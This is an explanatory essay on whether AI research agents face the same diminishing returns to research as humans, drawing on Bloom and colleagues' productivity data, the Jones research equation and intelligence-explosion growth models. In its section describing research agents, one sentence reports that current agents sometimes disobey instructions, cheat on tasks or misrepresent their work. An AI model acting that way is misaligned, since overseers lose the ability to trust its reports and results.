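# Whether AI research agents escape diminishing returns to research

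## What the low-hanging-fruit problem is

The low-hanging-fruit problem is the tendency of discoveries in a field to take more effort as the field matures, because researchers make the easier ones first. Economists also call this "fishing out" a pond of ideas. In the past, the number of scientists, engineers and inventors had to keep growing to maintain the pace of progress. Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now hand a growing share of their own research to AI systems, and how much this will speed up discovery depends a good deal on whether those systems face the same rising difficulty.

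The low-hanging-fruit problem concerns research productivity, which is a field's proportional rate of progress divided by the research effort spent on it. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) equivalently expresses growth as research productivity times the number of researchers. It measures effort by dividing research and development spending by the wage of skilled workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could hire.

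Progress can stay steady while research productivity falls. Suppose 100 engineers work on batteries, and the energy a battery stores per kilogram rises by 10 per cent a year. Each engineer accounts for 0.1 of a percentage point. Twenty years later, 400 engineers work on batteries and the energy stored per kilogram still rises by 10 per cent a year, so each engineer accounts for only 0.025 of a point. If employers cut the number back to 100, progress would slow to 2.5 per cent a year (assuming that the engineers do not get in each other's way). Computer chips followed the same pattern, with a larger fall in productivity. Bloom and colleagues estimate that doubling the density of a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

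Research productivity is measured here by proportional gains, so it can fall even when absolute gains hold steady. A battery that goes from 100 units to 110 and later from 200 to 210 gains ten units each time, but the first gain is 10% and the second is only 5%. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge this distinction, suggesting that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

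### Three causes of the decline

The low-hanging-fruit problem, in the strict sense, is depletion. Further discoveries take more effort because researchers have already made the easier ones. Depletion comes from the problem being studied. In an extreme case from software, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a piece of code already runs at half the efficiency the chip allows, nobody can do more than double its efficiency, whoever the programmers are and however they divide the work. Most fields are further from their limits, and in most of them easy discoveries would gradually become rarer.

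Duplication, which economists call "stepping on toes", is the loss that arises when many researchers work at once and repeat or crowd each other's work. In a patent race, several firms run parallel programmes, and all of them bear the cost of what may be a single invention. Duplication depends on how many people are working at the time, not on the state of knowledge, so a field that halved its staff would immediately have less duplication but the same depletion. Researchers can also crowd each other without repeating the same work. Evans (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, observes of AI research that ten thousand people who converge on one paradigm do not explore ten thousand directions. Economists disagree about the size of the loss. Bloom and colleagues expect it to be worse when a field doubles its effort within a year than when it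 grows slowly, and they cite a suggestion that larger numbers might even help, because researchers benefit from a bigger network.

The burden of knowledge is the growing time a person must spend learning before reaching the frontier of a field. This cause of diminishing returns lies in the human researcher. The economist Benjamin Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, starts from the fact that people are born knowing almost nothing and absorb information at a limited rate, so they have more to learn as knowledge accumulates. A researcher can respond by studying for more years, which leaves fewer for research, or by mastering a narrower area, which means relying on colleagues. Jones illustrates this reliance with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither really knew how to turn the architecture into a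 working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

In economy-wide data, the burden of knowledge looks very much like depletion. In Jones's model it slows growth in much the same way, and he allows that both may operate together. A rising cost per discovery therefore doesn't show whether ideas became harder to find or researchers needed longer to learn enough to find them. The difference mattered little as long as all researchers were human.

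Bloom and colleagues mention two other possible causes. Established firms may have shifted their research towards defending their market position, and a decline in spending on basic research may have hurt everything that builds on it. Neither explanation depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find, and it is not obvious that replacing human researchers with AI agents would fix either problem.

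### The research equation

Most of the later literature works with an equation that goes back to a different economist, Charles Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Leaving out a constant, it reads:

new ideas per year = R^λ × A^(1−β)

R is research effort, and A is the stock of ideas, which in practice means the level of the technology, such as the density of chips or the yield of a crop. The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated research. Doubling the effort produces twice as many new ideas if λ is 1, but only about 1.4 times as many if λ is 0.5.

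The exponent β (beta) measures depletion. When β is 0, the flow of new ideas grows in proportion to the stock, so a constant staff can sustain the same percentage growth forever. When β is between 0 and 1, old ideas still help researchers find new ones, but not enough for a constant staff to sustain that growth rate. When β is above 1, each addition to the stock makes the next one smaller even in absolute terms.

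Dividing the equation by A and then by R gives research productivity:

research productivity = R^(λ−1) × A^(−β)

When λ is below 1, the factor in R shrinks as more researchers work at once, and when β is above 0, the factor in A shrinks as ideas accumulate. The model has no separate term for the burden of knowledge, which also grows with the stock of ideas. Any estimate of β from human data therefore includes both depletion and the time humans spend learning.

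*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of ways to estimate such equations, focuses on the ratio r = λ/β. This ratio, the return to research effort, is the number of times a technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Along a path of steady growth, the technology grows at r times the rate of effort, so if effort grows by 4 per cent a year and r is 0.5, the technology improves by 2 per cent a year. Once AI systems do the research and better systems amount to more researchers, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and fades if it is below 1 (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*).

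Historical data allow a better estimate of r than of λ and β separately, because the number of researchers and the stock of ideas rose together. If effort grows by 4 per cent and progress is 2 per cent, λ = 1 with β = 2 fits as well as λ = 0.5 with β = 1. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes this point about the whole economy. Lowering λ from 1 to ¾ also lowers the estimate of β, since some of the decline in research productivity then counts as crowding. The paper also offers a variant without any depletion, in which growth depends only on the logarithm of the number of researchers.

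This matters when research effort jumps suddenly, though it would be a technicality if effort always grew by a few per cent a year. If a laboratory multiplies its effort by a hundred overnight, it initially gets new ideas a hundred times as fast with λ = 1, but only ten times as fast with λ = 0.5. Two economies with identical records could therefore respond quite differently to a sudden, large increase in the number of artificial researchers.

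### What an AI research agent is

An AI research agent is an AI system that plans, runs and reports research steps by itself. It combines a language model, which is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text, with software that lets the model search the web and the literature, write and run programs, read the results and choose what to try next. Many copies can work at the same time.

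According to Chan and colleagues, the best systems in late 2026 can complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, up from tasks that took seconds in 2023. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reviewed the literature, proposed hypotheses and spent hundreds of hours of processor time on real experiments, but they committed too early to unpromising approaches. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), agents repaired their own experimental pipeline, rechecked every record and withdrew an earlier claim. But Chan and colleagues note that current systems sometimes disobey instructions, cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work, and that people still have to step in.

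How an AI research agent is produced may matter more to the low-hanging-fruit problem than how skilled it is. A human researcher takes decades to train and cannot transfer that training to anyone else. A company trains a model once, at great expense, and can then run as many copies as its computers can hold, each with everything the original learned. The copies still need computing power to run, and their experiments require either more computing power or a physical laboratory.

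### The argument that agents face the same decline

The case for pessimism about agents is short:

1. Depletion belongs to the problem. How hard the remaining discoveries are depends on the subject and on what researchers have already found.
2. Changing the researcher leaves the problem unchanged.
3. AI research agents therefore face the same depletion as human researchers.

The premise in step 1 has a long history, since theories of technological growth, as Evans remarks, locate the difficulty of discovery in the space of ideas. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), which is on the whole optimistic about artificial researchers, accepts that AI research probably gets harder, as other research does. The conclusion in step 3 is only that discoveries take more effort as research proceeds, which leaves open how fast agents can make them. Agents could do a century's work in a year and still need far more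 effort for the last discovery than for the first.

There are four ways in which the argument could fail, or hold and matter less than it seems to.

Part of the slowdown may have come from the burden of knowledge, the time human researchers must spend learning what is already known. The historical figures that make depletion look so severe include this burden, but a copied model doesn't have to repeat the learning. If learning time accounts for much of the measured β, agents should see a gentler decline than people did, even though all three steps are true. Nobody can determine that share from the aggregate record, and it could be small.

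Agents may also find different things easy. Step 3 follows only if the remaining discoveries have roughly the same order of difficulty for humans and agents. A system that can test a hundred thousand candidates, or that has read two literatures no single person has read, might find easy discoveries in a field that people have worked on for decades. It would presumably use those up in turn, so this would only delay diminishing returns. Early evidence is not encouraging. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (Tang and Yang, 2026) found that the ideas of current agents cluster more tightly than those in human papers from the same research area.

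Even if the whole argument is right, agents may multiply faster than ideas run out. Humans kept research progressing by adding people, and agents could increase research effort much more quickly. Chan and colleagues estimate that, once AI systems match experts at about today's running costs, a single leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. They add that this automated workforce could then grow a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. *From AGI to ASI* suggests on similar grounds that the rising difficulty of research may be only a minor friction.

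The weakness of this reply is that millions of copies of one model, all starting from the same knowledge, might well duplicate each other's work more than people with different educations do. A low λ would cancel much of the gain. Cunningham and colleagues also warn that even full automation of AI research need not produce runaway growth if new ideas become hard enough to find.

Finally, new fields open, each with easy discoveries of its own. Steam power gave way to electricity, and later came the internal combustion engine, the semiconductor and gene editing. If new fields open often enough, overall research productivity can stay constant even as every field is depleted. But people have been opening new fields all along, and Bloom and colleagues still found research productivity falling for the American economy as a whole. Agents would have to open fields using fewer resources than people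 have. The history of AI research itself offers little reassurance. Evans reports that each breakthrough, from the image-recognition network AlexNet to large language models, made room for more ideas, which researchers then exhausted faster than before.

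## What the record of human research shows

Most of the evidence that research productivity has fallen comes from a study by Bloom and colleagues, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2020. It tests the assumption in many growth models that research productivity stays constant. If it did, a field with ten times as many researchers would progress ten times as fast.

### Chips, crops, medicine, firms and the whole economy

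Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing research spending by the average earnings of men with a college degree. If a field expands by hiring less able people, it pays them less, so each of them adds less to measured effort, and their lower ability should not show up as falling research productivity. This adjustment for ability is imperfect, because the average graduate may also have become less able as more people went to college, but dividing by national income per person instead gives similar results.

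Computer chips are the clearest example of diminishing returns to research. The number of transistors on a chip has grown by about 35 per cent a year since 1971. To estimate the research effort behind this growth, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" adds up the research budgets of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 firms that make the industry's equipment, and finds an 18-fold rise. The rise is 8-fold if each budget is counted only in proportion to the share of the firm's patents that concern semiconductors, and 26-fold under a broader count. Intel's research alone grew 347-fold, but this probably reflects Intel's growth from a start-up more than growth in the industry's research, since Intel did only 0.4 per cent of that research in 1971.

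In farming, the study tracks American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing about 1.5 per cent a year on average, while research on better seeds increased between 6-fold and 23-fold depending on the crop. Research productivity fell less if research on pesticides and herbicides also counts as effort. On that broader measure, effort on cotton rose only 1.7-fold, and cotton is the one case where research productivity rose.

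Research productivity is harder to measure in medicine. One approach compares the number of new drugs that American regulators approve each year with the industry's research spending. By this measure, productivity fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, leaving it 5-fold below its 1970 level in 2014. Another approach divides the years of life saved from a disease by the number of clinical trials or publications about it, because spending figures for single diseases are hard to get. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006.

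"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also examines firms listed on the stock market, since a few case studies might not be typical. It uses growth in sales, employment, market value or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas, and finds that research productivity fell at more than 85 per cent of firms. These data are rougher than the case studies, because a firm's sales can grow for reasons unrelated to research and the main sample includes only decades in which a firm grew.

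For the whole American economy, the measure of progress is total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that more labour and capital do not explain. Research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold. The slowdown in growth accounts for less than a factor of two, so most of that fall comes from the extra effort. At this rate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

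The following estimates come from the 2017 working paper. For the crops, effort includes only research on seeds, and for the two diseases it is the number of publications that report clinical trials.

| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole US economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | 41-fold | 3.4 |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold | 0.2 |
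| Corn | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold | 7.2 |
| Soybeans | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 19-fold | 6.3 |
| Cotton | 1969–2009 | 11-fold | 4-fold | 2.5 |
| Wheat | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | 12-fold | 6.8 |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | 5-fold | n/a |
| Breast cancer | 1975–2006 | 16-fold | 23-fold | n/a |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold | n/a |
| Listed firms, by sales | three decades | 4-fold | 9-fold | 1.1 |

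Chips have the lowest β in the table despite an 18-fold fall in research productivity, because β measures how much harder research gets with each improvement in the technology, and chips improved enormously. Chip density doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014 while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of density lowered research productivity by just 13 per cent. In the economy as a whole, total factor productivity has doubled less than twice since the 1930s, while research effort has doubled four and a half times. If duplication is ignored (λ = 1), the return to research effort, r, is 1/β, or about 5 for chips and 0.3 for the whole economy. Bloom and colleagues suggest that research productivity in chips fell so quickly because demand for better chips was strong enough to justify adding many researchers.

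The general pattern holds under some changes of method. With λ set to ¾, research productivity declines more slowly, but it still declines almost everywhere. The blog Nintil points to a follow-up by Böing and Hünermund (2020), which indicates that the decline extends beyond the United States.

### Whether new fields make up for old ones

To test whether new fields can offset depletion in old ones, Bloom and colleagues consider an extreme case in which nobody can improve an existing product and all growth comes from inventing new kinds of product. Research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, so if researchers were still as good at inventing new kinds of product as they were then, growth should have risen 23-fold too. Instead, it slowed a little. So even on the assumption most favourable to new fields, research productivity fell.

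Some economists had earlier defended constant research productivity by proposing that a larger economy makes more products and spreads its researchers over all of them, so the number of researchers per product stays the same. Total research effort could then rise for decades without speeding up progress in any one product, and research productivity would only appear to fall. The case studies count against this explanation because the number of researchers working on corn yields or chip density rose steeply.

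Bloom and colleagues admit that all the additional researchers might have gone into improving existing products, while a constant number of people invented new kinds of product as productively as ever. They find this unlikely, because no growth model explains why a growing economy would add nobody to the research that is still most productive. If it were true, the outlook for AI agents would be encouraging, since they could go straight to the neglected work of opening new fields.

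A more basic objection, which Guzey, Rischel and colleagues raise in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, is that the case studies cannot show whether new fields make up for slowdowns in old ones. They quote Nicholas Bloom himself, who said in an interview that individual areas obviously slow down and that the question is whether enough new fields appear to offset this. The answer therefore depends entirely on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues consider a terrible measure of innovation.

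They have a point, and Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that some productivity growth may come from moving resources between firms rather than from innovation. But for measurement error to explain the whole decline in research productivity, actual growth today would have to be about 40 times what the statistics show, assuming the figures for the 1930s are about right.

Within a single field, the supply of discoveries sometimes recovers. Research productivity in cancer rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s before it began to fall, and approvals of new drugs picked up after 2007. Bloom and colleagues take the cancer data as a sign that ideas in some areas get easier to find before they get harder to find. A recovery can last a decade or more, which would matter to anyone planning research in that field, even if it doesn't change the long-run trend.

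### Whether ideas or growth became harder to find

Bloom and colleagues mostly infer the number of ideas from growth, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. An essay in the magazine Asterisk gives the example of seed companies that keep developing better varieties that farmers don't buy, perhaps because trying a new seed is risky. Yields would stagnate, and by this method, plant breeders would appear to have become less productive.

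In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) linked patents to census records of private American businesses with employees, from 1977 to 2021. The familiar puzzle appears in their data, where research spending rose threefold while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. To investigate it, they examined separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still lead to growth.

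The first step seems to work as well as it ever did. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of research have risen. Asterisk, using a 2025 draft of the study, puts the increase at about 50 per cent since 1977, though the data vary enough that the trend could be flat. Breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, tripled per research dollar. Fort and colleagues also estimate that a firm that spent 10 per cent more on research had about 2.6 per cent more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.8 per cent more by the 2010s.

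The second step has not weakened either. Firms whose stock of patents grows faster still raise their sales per worker faster. The growth in sales per worker that a firm's own patents do not explain has declined, particularly after 2002. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be gaining less from each other's ideas.

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of firms. Bloom and colleagues took their firm-level evidence from listed companies, where plain patent counts per research dollar did fall. But listed companies account for a shrinking share of American patents (down from 63 to 55 per cent), and invention has moved from manufacturing towards information and professional services. The two studies also adjust research spending differently. Bloom and colleagues use wages, while Fort and colleagues use consumer prices, which they consider the cautious choice because it makes the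 increase in research effort look larger.

*The Rising Returns to R&D* (Ando, Bessen and Wang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on patent counts. It covers American manufacturing from 1976 to 2018 and finds that an extra dollar of research now adds considerably more to a firm's output than it once did. However, competitors' research has also become more effective, so each innovation becomes obsolete sooner. A company can get more from its research than it used to and still lose its lead within a few years, while the economy as a whole grows no faster.

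The Asterisk essay blames markets. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that the average firm's productivity grew as fast as before while less productive firms gained market share from more productive ones. It also cites Akcigit and Ates, who attribute most of the decline in competition to lagging firms no longer catching up with the leaders. The essay admits that nobody has a clear explanation for why markets changed this way.

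This evidence weakens the case for depletion but doesn't rule it out. The steady link between patents and growth makes it less likely that patents have simply become worthless. But patents are only a subset of ideas, as Fort and colleagues acknowledge, and the ideas that firms don't patent could be the ones that have become scarce.

The two studies also measure different things. Fort and colleagues divide new patents by research spending, while research productivity depends on percentage progress. In the research equation with λ at 1, new ideas per researcher are proportional to A^(1−β), which rises as ideas accumulate whenever β is below 1. More patents per dollar is therefore evidence against severe depletion (β above 1) but is compatible with milder depletion, such as a β of 0.5.

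The market explanation also fits some fields better than others. It could account for much of the change in national productivity or in the sales of listed firms, and perhaps for some of the slowdown in crop yields, which depend on what farmers plant. It explains much less about chips, which still needed 18 times the researchers, because the number of transistors on a chip does not depend on whether the best firms gain market share. But chips also have the lowest β in the table. The highest estimates of β come from fields with less clear technical measures of progress, which is a reason to doubt that a β of 3.4 for the whole economy reflects only the difficulty of finding ideas.

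If Fort and colleagues are right, adding researchers will do less for economic growth than the usual argument suggests. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), where Goldschlag works, argues that a growing supply of AI geniuses would be what the economy needs if ideas were getting harder to find, but not if something else is holding growth back. In that case, AI agents that produced twice as many inventions would face the same unadventurous customers and entrenched competitors as human inventors do.

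This applies to growth in the wider economy more than to progress within one technology. A laboratory that discovers a better way to train AI models can use it immediately, without persuading farmers to adopt it or taking market share from anyone. Its progress depends on how much more research each further improvement takes. Even the optimistic firm data give reason for some caution. They imply that a firm that doubled its research spending in the 2010s could expect only about 40 per cent more patents, though this estimate is based on a correlation and may not hold for such a large change.

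### Percentage gains or absolute gains

The dispute over how to measure research productivity is sharpest for chips. Guzey and colleagues calculate that the number of transistors on a chip was growing about 1.16 million times faster in 2014 than in 1971. Researchers became 64,197 times more productive if an idea adds a fixed number of transistors, but 18 times less productive if it adds a fixed percentage. The data fit both definitions equally well. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* also questions why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

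Guzey and colleagues also accuse Bloom and colleagues of inconsistency. Bloom and colleagues measure chips and crops by percentage gains but life expectancy by absolute gains, reasoning that life expectancy has tended to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues note that crop yields have also risen in roughly a straight line, yet the study measures them in percentages. They argue that defining an idea by whatever progress has looked like in the past will always make the output of ideas roughly constant, so research productivity will fall whenever the number of researchers rises.

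Bloom and colleagues call their definition a convenient one. They chose percentage gains because the growth models they wanted to test are about percentage growth, which is a reasonable choice for that purpose. Their use of absolute gains in medicine works against their conclusion, because life expectancy that rises by 1.8 years every decade grows by a smaller percentage each time. A percentage measure would have made the decline look worse.

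The choice of measure also matters less outside the chip industry than the figure of 64,197 suggests. If crop yields rise by a constant amount each year, research productivity measured by absolute gains still falls by about as much as research effort rose, which is 6-fold to 23-fold for seeds. For the whole economy, where productivity has roughly tripled since the 1930s, measuring absolute gains would reduce the fall in research productivity from 41-fold to a little over tenfold. The choice reverses the result only for chips, which improved more than a million-fold.

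Even for chips, percentages seem the better measure. A whole chip held a few thousand transistors in 1971, and adding a few thousand more would not count as an achievement now. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, observes that the study became famous less for its test of growth models than for documenting that technological improvement keeps requiring more research. That finding doesn't depend on how an idea is defined. Keeping chip density doubling every two years took 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in 1971, and any assessment of whether AI agents can keep up such a pace has to account for that increase.

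### How much of the decline is human

Some of this decline may come from the burden of knowledge, and Benjamin Jones looked for signs of that burden in patent records. According to Bloom and colleagues, he found that inventors were filing their first patent at older ages and that research teams had grown. Larger teams fit his argument that inventors specialise more narrowly as knowledge accumulates.

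These trends are good evidence that the burden of knowledge exists, but they don't show how large it is. Fort and colleagues point out that Jones connects age and team size to economic growth through a theoretical model, without linking them to data on aggregate output. Bloom and colleagues treat his evidence as complementary to their own and don't try to separate depletion from the burden of knowledge. None of these studies estimates how much of the decline comes from each cause.

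It is possible to say a little about how each part of the burden would affect the figures. Longer education probably explains less than one might think. Research effort in the study by Bloom and colleagues is research spending, which leaves out most of the years that future inventors spend at university. If people start their careers later, the economy has fewer researchers at any one time, but each of them doesn't necessarily produce less per year. (They may, if they miss their most creative years.)

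Larger teams directly lower measured research productivity. If an invention that once took one engineer now takes three specialists, productivity has fallen by two-thirds, even if the invention is no more difficult. The time that employed researchers spend keeping up with the literature also lowers measured productivity, because their employers pay for it out of the research budget. If human limitations account for a large share of the decline, narrow expertise and the need to keep learning are probably the main reasons.

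Human limits may not fully explain diminishing returns to research. Corn and cotton breeders presumably draw on much the same biology and need a similar education, yet β is 7.2 for corn and 2.5 for cotton. The rise in cancer research productivity up to the mid-1980s is also hard to explain by a burden that only grows. Both observations are weak evidence, since the estimates are noisy and many other things differ between crops and between decades.

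Copying a trained model would remove the need to train each new researcher from scratch. A model with real expertise in several fields would also need fewer specialist colleagues and could in principle combine the skills that Hoff and Faggin brought to the microprocessor.

A copy of an AI agent still lacks information about results published after its training, so it has to find and read them as a person would, or its developer has to train a new model. It also lacks practical knowledge that nobody has written down, such as how a particular instrument behaves on a humid day. Where people have to check an agent's findings, they still need years of education in the field.

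How much the human share matters depends on the starting estimate of β. Fully automated research can accelerate only if β is below 1 (with λ at 1). If the figure of 3.4 for the American economy is right, the burden of knowledge would have to account for more than 70 per cent of β for copied researchers to bring it below 1. For listed firms, with a β of 1.1, about a tenth would be enough. For chip density, β was already well below 1 with human researchers, although denser chips do not do research by themselves.

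## What growth models predict when machines replace researchers

Unlike chips, AI agents can do research, but in most fields their discoveries would not produce more agents. A better battery or a higher-yielding corn plant adds nothing to the workforce that developed it. AI research is the main exception, because better software lets the same computers run more agents, or more capable ones. In the research equation, progress slows when the workforce is fixed, but can slow or accelerate when the workforce grows with the technology.

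### A fixed workforce of agents

Suppose a company replaces the human researchers in a field with a much larger workforce of agents and never adds to it. Research effort R then stays constant, and the research equation has a simple solution. A^β rises by the same amount every year, while the growth rate of A is inversely proportional to A^β. If growth starts at g₀, then after t years it is:

growth rate = 1 / (1/g₀ + βt)

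The size of the workforce affects only g₀. As time passes, βt becomes much larger than 1/g₀, and growth approaches 1/(βt) however many agents the company runs.

Suppose λ and β are both 1, the technology starts at a level of 1, and human researchers improve it by 5 per cent in the first year. They add 0.05 to the level every year. Agents that supply 100 times the effort add 5 every year, so growth jumps to 500 per cent.

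| Years | Level with humans | Growth with humans | Level with agents | Growth with agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% | 1 | 500% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 4.8% | 6 | 83% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 4% | 26 | 19% |
| 20 | 2 | 2.5% | 101 | 5% |
| 100 | 6 | 0.8% | 501 | 1% |

Growth returns to 5 per cent after about 20 years, when the technology level reaches 100. By then the agents have advanced the technology as far as the human workforce would have in 2,000 years, using the same amount of research effort. Depletion is as severe as before. The company has gained a large one-time advance, but after a century its field grows only slightly faster than one that people still run.

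The size of the lasting advantage depends on r. A workforce 100 times larger eventually makes the technology 100^r times as advanced as the smaller one would have made it by the same date. The advantage is 100-fold in the example, where r is 1, but only about fourfold with the r of about 0.3 implied by Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole American economy. With the r of about 5 for chips, the equation gives a ten billion-fold advantage, which no real chip could deliver, because it leaves out physical limits. Duplication would also reduce the advantage. If λ were 0.5 in the worked example, growth would return to 5 per cent after 18 years, with the technology only ten times better.

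*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026) presents a more general version of this result. In its model, population growth drives long-run growth, while saving and the share of resources devoted to research mainly affect how advanced the economy is at any given time. Replacing people with a fixed number of agents works like a large one-time increase in that share. The stock of knowledge can also shrink, so progress can fluctuate. When a large stock makes new ideas too hard to produce, innovation drops sharply, knowledge declines, and ideas become easier to find again.

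In practice the number of agents would probably keep rising for a while, because companies keep buying chips. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues report in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* that the total stock of computing power for AI has doubled every seven months since 2022. If the number of agents in a field grew at that rate, the technology would eventually double every seven months with an r of 1, or about every two years with an r of 0.3. But growth in the supply of chips depends on money, factories and power stations. Once that supply levels off, the technology's growth rate falls towards 1/(βt) again.

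### Better software as more researchers

When agents work on AI software, their results can increase the workforce without any new chips. If a discovery halves the computing power that an agent needs, the same computers can run twice as many agents. In the simplest version of this feedback loop, research effort grows in proportion to the technology. Replacing R with A in the research equation gives, apart from a constant:

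growth rate = A^(λ−β)

Growth speeds up as the level of technology, A, rises only if λ is greater than β, which is equivalent to r being above 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

When the software becomes twice as good, the company has twice as many agents. With λ at 0.7, they raise the pace of progress only 1.62-fold because they crowd each other. The remaining improvements also become harder to find. If β is 1, this depletion alone would halve the pace, so the next doubling takes 1.23 times as long. If β is 0.5, depletion alone would divide the pace by only 1.41, so the next doubling takes 0.87 times as long.

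| | λ = 0.7, β = 1 | λ = 0.7, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research effort, r | 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Time per doubling, compared with the last | 1.23 times | 0.87 times |
| Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a year | 30 years | 6 years |
| Agent-years per doubling, compared with the last | 2.46 times | 1.74 times |

Ideas get harder to find in both columns. Even when progress accelerates, each doubling takes 74 per cent more agent-years than the last. The agents finish sooner only because there are twice as many of them each time, so a feedback loop can speed up progress without making ideas any easier to find.

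Taken literally, the accelerating example reaches infinity in less than eight years, because the times for successive doublings add up to a finite total. Economists call this a singularity, and it mostly shows that the equation stops being realistic at some point. In the slowing example, progress never stops, and ten doublings in 30 years would still make the software about a thousand times better. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) likewise notes that in standard growth models, diminishing returns alone cannot halt a technology's progress.

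The mathematician Irving John Good (1966) described such a loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He considered a machine that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design even better machines, and Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

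The research equation shows why the conclusion is less certain than that. In both columns of the table, machines keep designing better machines, but progress accelerates in only one. Good's argument establishes that this loop exists, but not how quickly design becomes harder. He could still be right that machines would leave human intelligence far behind, since even a slowing loop could do that given enough time.

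Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, reduced Good's claim to a single equation. One parameter determines whether each gain in capability makes the next gain easier or harder. Growth fades towards zero if gains get harder, and capability becomes infinite in finite time if they get easier. Davidson and colleagues point out that the parameter combines two opposing effects, the rising difficulty of finding new ideas and the machine's growing ability to do research.

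### Tasks that stay human

Feedback loops of this sort already exist. Chan and colleagues give the example of computer chips, which run the software that engineers use to design better chips. That loop has not caused explosive growth, presumably in part because engineers still do much of the work.

Aghion and colleagues are best known in this debate for suggesting that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". The idea comes from the economist William Baumol. Manufacturing became far more efficient over the twentieth century while teaching and nursing did not, so those services take up a growing share of spending and hold back overall growth. As The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains, Aghion and colleagues apply this to research as well, because producing an idea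 takes many steps, and automating most of them has a very different effect from automating all of them.

If agents can do 90 hours of a 100-hour research project and people have to do the other 10, agents that work ten times as fast as people cut the project to 19 hours. Agents that work a hundred times as fast cut it to about 11, and infinitely fast agents would still leave 10. Near that limit, better software barely speeds up research. Effort is effectively fixed, so growth falls towards 1/(βt), as it does with a fixed workforce.

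This example assumes that agents cannot make up for any shortage of human work. Many growth models use the more optimistic Cobb–Douglas assumption, under which more agent work can always compensate for scarce human work, though less and less effectively. If agents do a share *a* of the tasks, research effort grows in proportion to A^*a*, and progress accelerates only if *a* × λ is larger than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, agents would have to do more than 71 per cent of the tasks for progress to accelerate. If β is 1 instead, even complete automation would not be enough.

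Real research probably falls between these assumptions. A laboratory with too few people to check results could have its agents document their work more thoroughly or run experiments that are easier to verify, but it would still need some human checking. People may also do a smaller share of the work as agents improve, so a bottleneck today may not last. Both assumptions also imply that agents can make every kind of discovery, which may not be true.

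### The initial speed-up and the ceiling on software

The r threshold determines whether progress accelerates, but not how fast it is at the start or how far it can go, which may matter just as much. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) estimates all three. It simulates an AI company whose agents have taken over all its research while its supply of computing power stays the same.

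A fixed supply of experimental compute slows the loop just as human tasks do under the Cobb–Douglas assumption. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments. Their central values for λ and β (0.6 and 0.25) would give an r of 2.4 if better software multiplied every input to research, but it multiplies only the thinking, so the effective r is 1.2. They consider values from 0.4 to 3.6 plausible and put the chance that progress accelerates at about 60 per cent.

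One analysis assumes that 30 equally capable agents initially replace each human researcher, and that each agent thinks 30 times as fast. This increases research labour 900-fold, but in the analysis's simple model it makes progress only about 15 times as fast. The larger number of researchers contributes a factor of only 2.8, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate each other's work and share the same computers for experiments. Faster thinking contributes a factor of 5.5, because it doesn't cause duplication, though the limit on experiments still applies. A laboratory that had to choose would therefore do better with fewer, faster agents than with many slow ones.

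Davidson and Houlden compare this figure with other estimates. In a survey that used the same scenario, five AI researchers gave overall estimates that imply software progress would be about 10 times faster. Their estimates for the separate sources of improvement imply it would be 28 times faster. Davidson and Houlden settle on a range from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8. They chose a cautious median partly because weaker AI systems will already have made the easiest improvements before full automation arrives. The evidence for the range is thin, consisting mostly of opinions and a model with assumed parameters.

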